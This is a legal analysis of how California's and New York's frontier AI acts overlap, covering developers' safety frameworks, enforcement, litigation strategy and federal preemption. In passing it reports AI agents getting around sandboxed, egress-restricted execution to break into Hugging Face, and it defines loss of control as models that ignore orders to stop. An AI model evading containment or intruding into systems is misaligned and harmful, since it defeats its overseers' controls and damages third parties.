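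Companies sometimes withhold a product from one state. In August 2025, the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi rather than comply with a state law on age checks. But Fernhill's business customers build products on its model, and some of those products have users in New York. James could argue that the new version was therefore operating there. She could also argue that it was only an update to a model Fernhill already offered in the state. Fernhill may lose less from a four-day delay than from that dispute.

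### Whether the stricter state sets the rule for everyone

The political scientist David Vogel called the spread of strict rules from large, wealthy markets the "California effect". In *Trading Up* (1995), he described how California's limits on car emissions became a model for other states and for Congress. Carmakers wanted access to California, and once they had paid to build cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose similar rules elsewhere. German carmakers that already made cleaner cars for the American market gained from stricter European standards and supported them.

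*The Brussels Effect* (2012), by law professor Anu Bradford, explains why companies outside the European Union often follow its rules worldwide. Bradford argues that a market can set the global rule if it is large, can enforce its rules and chooses strict ones. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving, and must find it impractical or too expensive to treat each market differently.

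California and New York together produce more than a fifth of US economic output, so few large developers would give up either market. Moving elsewhere would not help much, because the New York act applies if a company's model is available in the state, wherever the company is based.

The states' ability to enforce their laws is less certain. James's unit was still hiring in November, and neither state has won a case under its frontier AI act. But weak enforcement matters less when complying takes little work, such as when a developer only has to send California a report it has already written for New York.

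A developer can treat the two states differently for some duties but not others. It can easily send two incident reports on different days, but it cannot train the same model to a different standard of care for each state. Bradford's theory therefore predicts a single standard for testing, training and published promises. The theory also predicts a single standard for incident reports, but only because running two procedures would cost more than it saves.

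California's text shaped New York's statute, and New York's shorter deadline may in turn affect what companies do in California. DLA Piper suggested in December 2025 that the two laws could create a "de facto national standard". That becomes more likely as other states copy them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, with examples including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

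### What companies did about data breaches

Laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen offer a precedent. California's law, the first in any state, took effect in July 2003 and covered only California residents. In early 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained personal records. It first notified about 35,000 Californians. After people and attorneys general elsewhere objected, it notified about 110,000 more people across the country, although no other state had such a law yet.

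ChoicePoint ended up following the strictest state's rule everywhere because the public found out that it was dividing its customers by state. Bradford's theory emphasizes the difficulty of such division, but ChoicePoint could do it easily because it had its customers' addresses. Public pressure will be weaker under the frontier AI acts, which keep incident reports confidential. If a developer reports promptly to New York and late to California, the public may never learn of it.

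California's and New York's frontier AI acts do not contradict each other in the way that some breach notification laws do. A developer that meets the stricter deadline also meets the looser one. Every state had a breach notification law by 2018, and companies still have to write a different letter for Massachusetts. California requires a general description of the breach, but Massachusetts forbids companies to describe the nature of the breach in their letters to residents.

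### How a strict reading can reward a vague promise

Both states enforce the developer's own promises, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less, even though this doesn't make its model safer. Suppose Fernhill had promised in its framework only that it "may engage outside evaluators where appropriate". Skipping the test would probably not have been a breach in either state, and the announcement that Fernhill had followed its framework would have been true. The late report would be the only remaining violation, and the combined maximum penalty would fall from $5–10 million to $1–2 million.

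A second enforcer strengthens this incentive. If Fernhill expects James to read every promise strictly, its lawyers will write the framework with her in mind. Californians then get the weaker promise too, even if Bonta would have read a stronger one more generously.

A developer can't make its framework as vague as it likes. The framework has to cover all ten topics, and New York requires detail on each. The developer must also publish and justify any material weakening of it, so customers and journalists can ask about the change. Large developers may also have to satisfy European officials, because signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must submit frameworks that meet set criteria.

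A company has less reason to weaken its promises if it does not expect to be caught breaking them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Better verification would make broken promises easier to find, but it could also make companies more cautious about promising anything.

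### What three developers changed

The frameworks that companies have published since the California act took effect show some of this caution, but they also contain new commitments.

| Developer | Before the act took effect | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Preparedness Framework, plus a separate document for legal duties |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, with a separate legal document added in December 2025 | Both documents, but the policy no longer contains a promise to pause unilaterally |
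| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Version 3.1, still a single document |

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the company's framework under the California act. The document is meant to satisfy "baseline legal requirements". The older Preparedness Framework remains in use and also covers practices that go beyond the law, according to OpenAI's announcement (2026).

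This division could matter in court. If Bonta accused OpenAI of breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, the company could reply that the act requires it to comply only with the legal document. Bonta could reasonably answer that the legal document says the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the older one for details. OpenAI would still risk a penalty if it falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary framework, because the ban on false statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

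Much of the new document leaves OpenAI room to decide later. The company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and it uses "a holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines", which works for both states because it sets no specific time limit.

Other passages are firm enough to create legal risk for OpenAI. One entry in a list of security measures reads, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default," which means that OpenAI isolates its running models and limits their outgoing connections. An attorney general could cite that entry against OpenAI over the July intrusion, though OpenAI could answer that the restrictions existed and the agents got around them.

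The document also defines the risk category of loss of control to include humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" supports the broad reading of the statutory term, because humans cannot reliably direct a model that ignores an order to stop. OpenAI would find it awkward to argue for the narrow reading after publishing this definition, although the definition does not settle what the statute means.

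In this document, OpenAI names California's act and the European code as examples of the laws it means to satisfy. It doesn't name New York's act, but since the two are only examples, it may intend the same text to serve New York. The text would need some care because, for instance, it gives a risk of more than 50 deaths as an example of severe harm, while both states also count serious injuries.

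Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). A new compliance framework would cover the California act "and other regulatory requirements", while the company's Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The announcement does not mention New York, whose governor signed the original RAISE Act on the same day.

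Anthropic also argued that the California act would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices. In early 2026, it removed from its voluntary policy the commitment to pause development even if competitors did not. It explained the change publicly and at length, but the act probably did not require it to, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy and not in the compliance framework. Even before the change, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones.

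Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework a week before Newsom signed the California act, and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. A GovAI researcher who reviewed the update in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers it an improvement. Google now tracks some dangers earlier and sets a higher standard for security against theft, including by its own employees. The reviewer also welcomes Google's apparent decision to keep one document, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to split theirs.

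However, the reviewer criticizes the new governance section for not specifying who can block a release. The security promises also have a wide exception. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a dangerous model to have the recommended level of security unless "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google may base that assessment on how well other companies protect similar models. To prove a breach, an attorney general would probably have to show that Google never made the assessment or that no reasonable company could have reached its conclusion.

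### Whether the acts made frameworks vaguer

Vague wording was common before either state could penalize a broken promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework. In the later version, the company replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

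They found similar changes in version 3.0 of Google's framework. An earlier version gave a model that doubled the pace of AI research as an example of a danger threshold. The new one referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google also stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw its decisions.

Both companies made these changes before Newsom signed the California act. They may have acted because they expected the law, but they could also have wanted more freedom to compete or decided their original thresholds were poorly chosen. Neither company published a clear explanation. The separate legal documents from OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence that the law affected what companies promise, because both said they wrote them to meet legal requirements.

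The same study scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, which the researchers adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the best score on each criterion would reach 54 percent. Companies could therefore promise much more by copying one another, without new research. The researchers concluded that current frameworks are better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold those companies to account.

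A more recent assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. Its panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The index says the frameworks have "weak teeth" and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and one of the panelists founded Encode, which sponsored the California bill.

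The grades do not measure how easily an attorney general could enforce a framework. A company can score low because its framework omits a topic or uses soft language, and a framework full of firm but trivial promises would be easy to enforce but score badly. The grades also do not show whether companies keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside checks on compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard audit exists.

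There is strong evidence that current frameworks are vague, but only weak evidence that the California act made them so. The New York act will provide another test of whether such laws make frameworks vaguer. If companies change "will" to "may" in their frameworks in the months around 1 January 2027, without a new scientific reason, the threat of a second enforcer will be a more likely explanation.

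### Why OpenAI asked California for stricter rules

Lawmakers can give developers less reason to write vague frameworks by putting duties in the statute, where developers cannot edit them. OpenAI asked California to do this on 21 August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the act to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

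OpenAI said it wanted to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". It had already tightened its own controls, which it said required substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A common rule would make its competitors bear similar costs. Vogel's German carmakers had the same reason to support stricter standards elsewhere. The request also let OpenAI present itself as a responsible company shortly after an embarrassing failure.

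Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI had made much the same point when it lobbied against the California bill in 2025, writing to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura added that the new protections might still be necessary, even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

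The suspicion is only partly convincing. If lawmakers kept the $500 million revenue threshold for the new duties, most start-ups would be exempt, and the duties would mainly affect rivals such as Anthropic and Google that can afford them. A developer just above the threshold would have more reason to complain. Kimura's objection would be much stronger if lawmakers applied the duties to every frontier developer.

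California could probably change practice nationwide by adopting this request, even if New York did not, because a developer cannot monitor a training run for only one state. New York Attorney General Letitia James could not enforce the new duty directly, but she could enforce a matching promise in a developer's safety framework.

OpenAI prefers that the single standard be federal. In June 2026 it proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states, an approach the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Under this plan, a rule that California adopted first could become the national rule, but California might then lose the power to strengthen it.

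## Taking a conflict between the two states to court

If Bonta and James interpret the same words differently, Fernhill can ask a court what the words mean before either of them sues, or it can wait and defend itself. Suing first lets Fernhill choose the question, but it also draws attention. A complaint filed in April 2027 over the meaning of "loss of control" would have to describe the laboratory accident and probably the late report.

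### Suing before the state does

Companies usually bring early challenges in federal court. They sue the attorney general because the Constitution largely protects the state itself from such suits. Under *Ex parte Young* (1908), a federal judge can stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used this route when it asked a federal court in California to bar Attorney General Bonta, "in his official capacity", from enforcing a law on training data.

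A developer must first show a credible threat of enforcement, but it doesn't have to wait for a subpoena. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, xAI passed this test because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. Fernhill could write to James, describe what it planned to do and ask whether she would sue. If she refused to rule it out, that would help Fernhill show a credible threat.

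Under *Pennhurst v. Halderman* (1984), federal courts may not order state officials to obey their own state's law. If Fernhill's only complaint is that James misreads the New York act, it has to sue in New York state court, which can issue a *declaratory judgment*, a ruling on what the law requires. Judges want a real dispute before they issue one, so a developer that has had no incident would probably not get one.

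### Which court hears which case

| Case | Court |
|---|---|
| Bonta seeks a penalty under the California act | California Superior Court |
| James seeks a penalty under the New York act | New York Supreme Court, which is the state's trial court |
| Fernhill argues that an attorney general misreads his or her own act | A state court in that attorney general's state |
| Fernhill argues that an act violates the US Constitution | A federal court in that state, or a state court as a defense |

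Fernhill probably could not move either penalty case to federal court. Companies often do this when they and the plaintiff are citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen for this purpose. A federal defense, such as free speech, does not turn a claim under state law into a federal case either.

Once James has sued, a federal judge will usually refuse to interfere. *Younger v. Harris* (1971) established this rule for criminal prosecutions, and later decisions extended it to similar civil cases. In *Sprint v. Jacobs* (2013), the Supreme Court explained that these civil cases typically punish a wrong and follow a state investigation. A suit for penalties under either act would probably qualify, so Fernhill would have to make its constitutional arguments in state court.

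Filing first does not guarantee a federal hearing either. Under *Hicks v. Miranda* (1975), the federal court must step aside even if the state sues later, as long as the federal case has not yet reached proceedings of substance on the merits. James could therefore respond to Fernhill's federal complaint by suing in state court the following week. Her lawsuit would not stop Fernhill from challenging California's act in a federal court in California.

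### Why no court has to reconcile the two acts

California and New York judges each decide what their own state's act means, and they have no duty to make the two acts consistent.

Fernhill could not easily bring both attorneys general before one state court. In *Franchise Tax Board v. Hyatt* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a Nevada court could not hear an inventor's suit against California's tax agency without California's consent. James could raise the same objection if Fernhill sued her in a California court. She probably could not bring her penalty claim there, because states traditionally do not enforce each other's penal laws.

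Exxon Mobil tried to sue two states' attorneys general in a single federal court. In 2016 it sued Massachusetts's attorney general in Texas, where it had its headquarters, and later added New York's. The Texas judge transferred the case to Manhattan, where another judge dismissed it in 2018. Fernhill could expect similar trouble if it sued James in San Francisco, since many federal courts doubt that they have power over an official who has only enforced her own state's law from within that state.

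The US Supreme Court could not settle the dispute about wording because each state's highest court has final authority over what that state's statutes mean. Federal appeals courts can ask those state courts what a term means, but would have to ask each one separately. The US Supreme Court could decide whether either act violates the Constitution, so a constitutional challenge is the only kind likely to produce one answer for both states.

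### Whether a ruling in one state counts in the other

A developer that loses in one state may be unable to contest the same facts in the other. Under the rule of *issue preclusion*, a court treats an issue as settled if an earlier court decided it after the parties disputed it, and had to decide it to reach judgment. The losing party must also have had a full and fair chance to argue its side.

Suppose a New York court finds after a trial that Fernhill released its new version on 15 February without the promised outside test. Bonta was not part of that case, but he could ask a California judge to hold Fernhill to the finding. He could probably do so even while Fernhill appealed, because New York treats a judgment as binding during an appeal. A California judgment is not binding during an appeal, and a New York court must give it the same effect that California would, so James might have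 to wait years to use a finding that Bonta had won.

A New York judgment may not help Bonta establish his most disputed fact, the date on which Fernhill discovered the accident. Fernhill's report was late in New York whether the 72 hours began on 1 March or 10 March. A New York judge could therefore find the report late without choosing between the dates, so a finding that the period began on 1 March would not bind Fernhill in California.

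A ruling on what a statute's words mean is less likely than a finding of fact to bind a court in the other state. If a California judge adopted the broad reading of "loss of control", Fernhill could still argue for the narrow one in New York, because the meaning of New York's statute is a different issue. The New York judge could find the California opinion persuasive but would not have to follow it.

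A victory protects Fernhill only against the attorney general it defeated. Bonta does not represent New York, and James had no chance to present her evidence in his case. Exxon faced the same problem when New York sued it over its statements to investors about climate change. Exxon won at trial in December 2019, but Massachusetts had sued it that October under different laws and continued with its case.

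Fernhill therefore has to win a disputed fact in both cases to be safe, because a loss in one may settle that fact against it in the other. This gives it a strong reason to settle before a judge makes findings. The settlement should specify that Fernhill admits nothing and that the agreement decides no issue for other cases.

### Vagueness and fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids a state from punishing people under a law so unclear that they cannot tell what it prohibits. Fernhill could argue that if two attorneys general with expert staff disagree about the same three words, a company cannot be expected to know what those words mean.

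The states would answer that an ambiguous law is not necessarily a vague one. A judge can apply the better of two readings of "loss of control". In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town's licensing rules for shops that sold drug paraphernalia. It explained that courts are more tolerant of unclear rules that regulate business and carry civil penalties, partly because companies can study the rules in advance and may be able to ask officials what they mean. Judges examine a rule more strictly if it restricts speech.

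The ruling on xAI's request for an injunction against California's training-data law is the closest guide so far. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. The law requires a "high-level summary" of a developer's datasets, and xAI argued that the phrase was vague. Judge Jesus Bernal thought it was probably clear enough because a list of twelve topics follows it. He also noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. He refused to consider problems that xAI had not shown it faced.

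By that reasoning, the duty to publish a framework should survive, since each act lists ten topics for it to cover. Neither act gives such a list for "loss of control," but a judge might look at how a developer itself uses the term, and OpenAI defines it in its published framework.

Fernhill's better argument is about fair notice in a particular case. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator had changed its policy on brief nudity and swearing only after the broadcasts. If Bonta sought a penalty from a developer for not reporting an intrusion just like the one at Hugging Face, the developer could cite Cal OES's public statement to make the same argument. Fernhill cannot rely on that statement because its accident injured someone. A vagueness argument is unlikely to defeat either act, but it could reduce a penalty or defeat an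 unusual claim.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. A successful speech argument would help a developer more than a vagueness argument because it could remove a whole duty. Much depends on how strictly the judge reviews the law:

- Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must show that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
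- Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which applies to much commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the relaxed test from *Zauderer* (1985), a state can generally require facts that are not controversial, unless the duty is unjustified or too burdensome.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the leading warning to California that courts may block reporting duties. The state had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and other disputed content. On 4 September 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that X's challenge to some of these duties was likely to succeed (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2024). It applied strict scrutiny because the reports forced X to reveal opinions on controversial subjects. California settled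 in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce those provisions. But New York had enacted a similar law, and X had to bring a second suit, against the state's attorney general, Letitia James, in June 2025.

xAI is now asking the same appeals court to go further. It sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, calling the training-data law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He applied the *Central Hudson* test and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to. The appeals court heard arguments on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports.

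Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why the appeal matters to both frontier AI acts. xAI, now SpaceXAI, wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, and a broad ruling in its favor could threaten nearly any disclosure law. California wants the relaxed test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting California on the ground that judges should be lenient toward laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. Even if California wins under the intermediate test, companies will have firmer grounds to sue than under the relaxed one.

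How well the argument works against the frontier AI acts may depend on what developers must disclose. Some of the required information is factual, such as a model's release date and whether outsiders tested it, but a summary of catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. Developers could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. It would not be enough for California to answer that developers' summaries of internal risk are confidential, because the reports in *Bonta* were also written for the state.

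The states can reply with good reason that the children's law made companies judge which speech was harmful, while the frontier AI acts are about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, and let developers choose their own danger thresholds. A New York court may be more receptive to this reply than a California one, because the federal appeals court for New York applied the relaxed test to Vermont's labeling requirement for products containing mercury in *National Electrical Manufacturers v. Sorrell* (2001).

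Developers also claim that disclosure laws take their trade secrets without payment. That claim is weaker here because both acts allow redactions. Sokhansanj (2026) calls California's redaction rule a "safety valve" in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

Free speech arguments would not help Fernhill much. The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, so it offers almost no defense for the announcement. Businesses already report workplace injuries to the government, and a judge is unlikely to treat a short accident report as a forced opinion. Fernhill's best speech argument is that if the state could not make it publish a framework, the state should not penalize it for breaking that framework by skipping the test.

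### The burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this a limit on how states may regulate that commerce. Developers once had a promising argument that New York may not control how a company trains a model in California, but *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened it. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states produced nearly all the pork its residents ate. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects in other states.

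Fernhill could still argue that the acts unlawfully discriminate against out-of-state developers, but neither act favors local ones. It could also argue that the acts burden interstate commerce too heavily. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may strike down a law if that burden clearly exceeds the law's local benefits. Fernhill would have to show a heavy burden, but sending a second copy of a report takes little work. New York's act is somewhat easier to defend than California's because it expressly requires a link to the state.

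Inconsistent state rules still matter if a company cannot follow both. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks, while Arkansas required straight ones. A driver crossing between the states would have had to change them, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. In *Ross*, the court treated such cases as mainly about transport such as trucks and trains, so a developer could not be sure that *Bibb* would apply to an AI model.

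Even if it did, Fernhill can follow both states' rules. Meeting New York's reporting deadline also satisfies California's. If James insists that evaluators test the exact version customers receive, Fernhill can comply without violating California's law, even if California would accept an earlier test. *Bibb* would become useful only if one state required what the other prohibited, which neither act does now. An example would be New York ordering developers to publish a test result that California ordered them to keep secret.

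xAI made a commerce argument against Colorado's AI law in April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. No court ruled on it before Colorado replaced the law.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

Valid federal law overrides, or *preempts*, state law that conflicts with it. The Trump administration has tried for a year to limit state AI laws, but as of 6 December 2026 nothing it has done preempts either frontier AI act.

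President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order directed the US attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and that states with "onerous" AI laws could lose certain broadband money. The Commerce Department was to identify such laws by 11 March, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

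An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush did not override Texas's rules on criminal appeals, even though he was trying to carry out an international court's judgment. To override those rules, he needed authority from the Constitution or Congress.

The Justice Department appears not to have sued over California's act or New York's. Its only known intervention was in Colorado, where it joined xAI's suit on 24 April. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. The department argued that Colorado denied people equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional discrimination while allowing some measures to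 promote diversity. The frontier AI acts contain no such rules, so the department would need a different legal argument to challenge them. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement law on 14 May, before any judge had ruled.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's to the extent of any conflict. The privacy group EPIC objected that the commission has no such power. The objection is strong, because an agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and a policy statement does not have the force of law.

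Congress clearly could preempt both acts, and lawmakers have drafted several bills that would. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, could have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that a September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws, while imposing a duty of care on AI companies.

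The FRONTIER Act is the most important bill for Fernhill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require safety frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports, and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the same areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names both states' frontier AI acts as targets of the bill. States could still enforce general laws, so Bonta could still bring a public nuisance claim like the one he filed against OpenAI.

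Trahan has since changed her position, calling in a new summary on 19 November for *floor preemption*, under which federal law sets a minimum and stronger state laws remain. This would not resolve the dispute between the states. Judges would also have to decide whether to compare whole acts or single duties, since New York is stricter on incident reports but only California protects safety staff.

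The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would make conflicting readings easier to resolve. If Bonta and James both opted in, they would be enforcing the same statute, and the US Supreme Court could decide what it means for both.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of this before New York's act takes effect. The FRONTIER Act was last recorded in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control the House. A preemption defense filed in early 2027 would therefore probably fail, though a developer should still raise it in case Congress acts during the lawsuit.

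### Whether a lawsuit is worth it

Suppose a federal challenge with one appeal would cost Fernhill $3 million. If the dispute were only about whether its report reached California late, Fernhill would spend that much to avoid a penalty of at most $1 million.

Fernhill might recover its legal fees if it won on constitutional grounds, but winning only a preliminary injunction would not be enough. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court denied fees to drivers who had won such an injunction against a Virginia law that the state then repealed. A legislature can often avoid paying fees by repealing a challenged law before a final judgment.

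Winning in one state might also change very little. If a judge blocked California's act, Fernhill would still have to publish a framework and report incidents under New York's. To stop doing so, it would have to win a second case or get a ruling from the US Supreme Court.

Litigation can expose the information a company wants to protect. xAI's trade-secret claim required it to show that its datasets qualified as secrets, which is hard without describing them. Fernhill would have to give the state's lawyers internal messages about its accident, and some could become public at trial. Customers might also reasonably ask why a company was fighting a duty to report injuries.

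Trade groups can spare their members some of this attention by suing for them. But courts often want evidence about particular companies. Crowell & Moring's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), which discusses a different case about children's social media, warns that associations may struggle to establish their right to sue for members.

Most large developers have complied without suing. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published their training-data summaries while xAI sued, and no developer appears to have challenged either frontier AI act. A ruling for xAI on appeal could change that, because it would make a free-speech challenge cheaper and more likely to succeed.

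The conflict between Bonta's and James's readings that is most likely to reach court is over whether a developer kept a promise in its own framework. A company can avoid conflicts over deadlines by reporting early. It can rewrite an unclear promise for the future, but it cannot run a test it skipped before a past release. The framework and the release date are public, so an attorney general can start a case without a confidential incident report. The same facts may also support a claim that the company misled the public, which lets the state seek court orders under its older laws. Those orders could delay future models, so a developer that would readily pay a $1 million penalty might fight them. One attorney general would probably file the case alone, in their own state's court, while the other waited for the judge's findings of fact.
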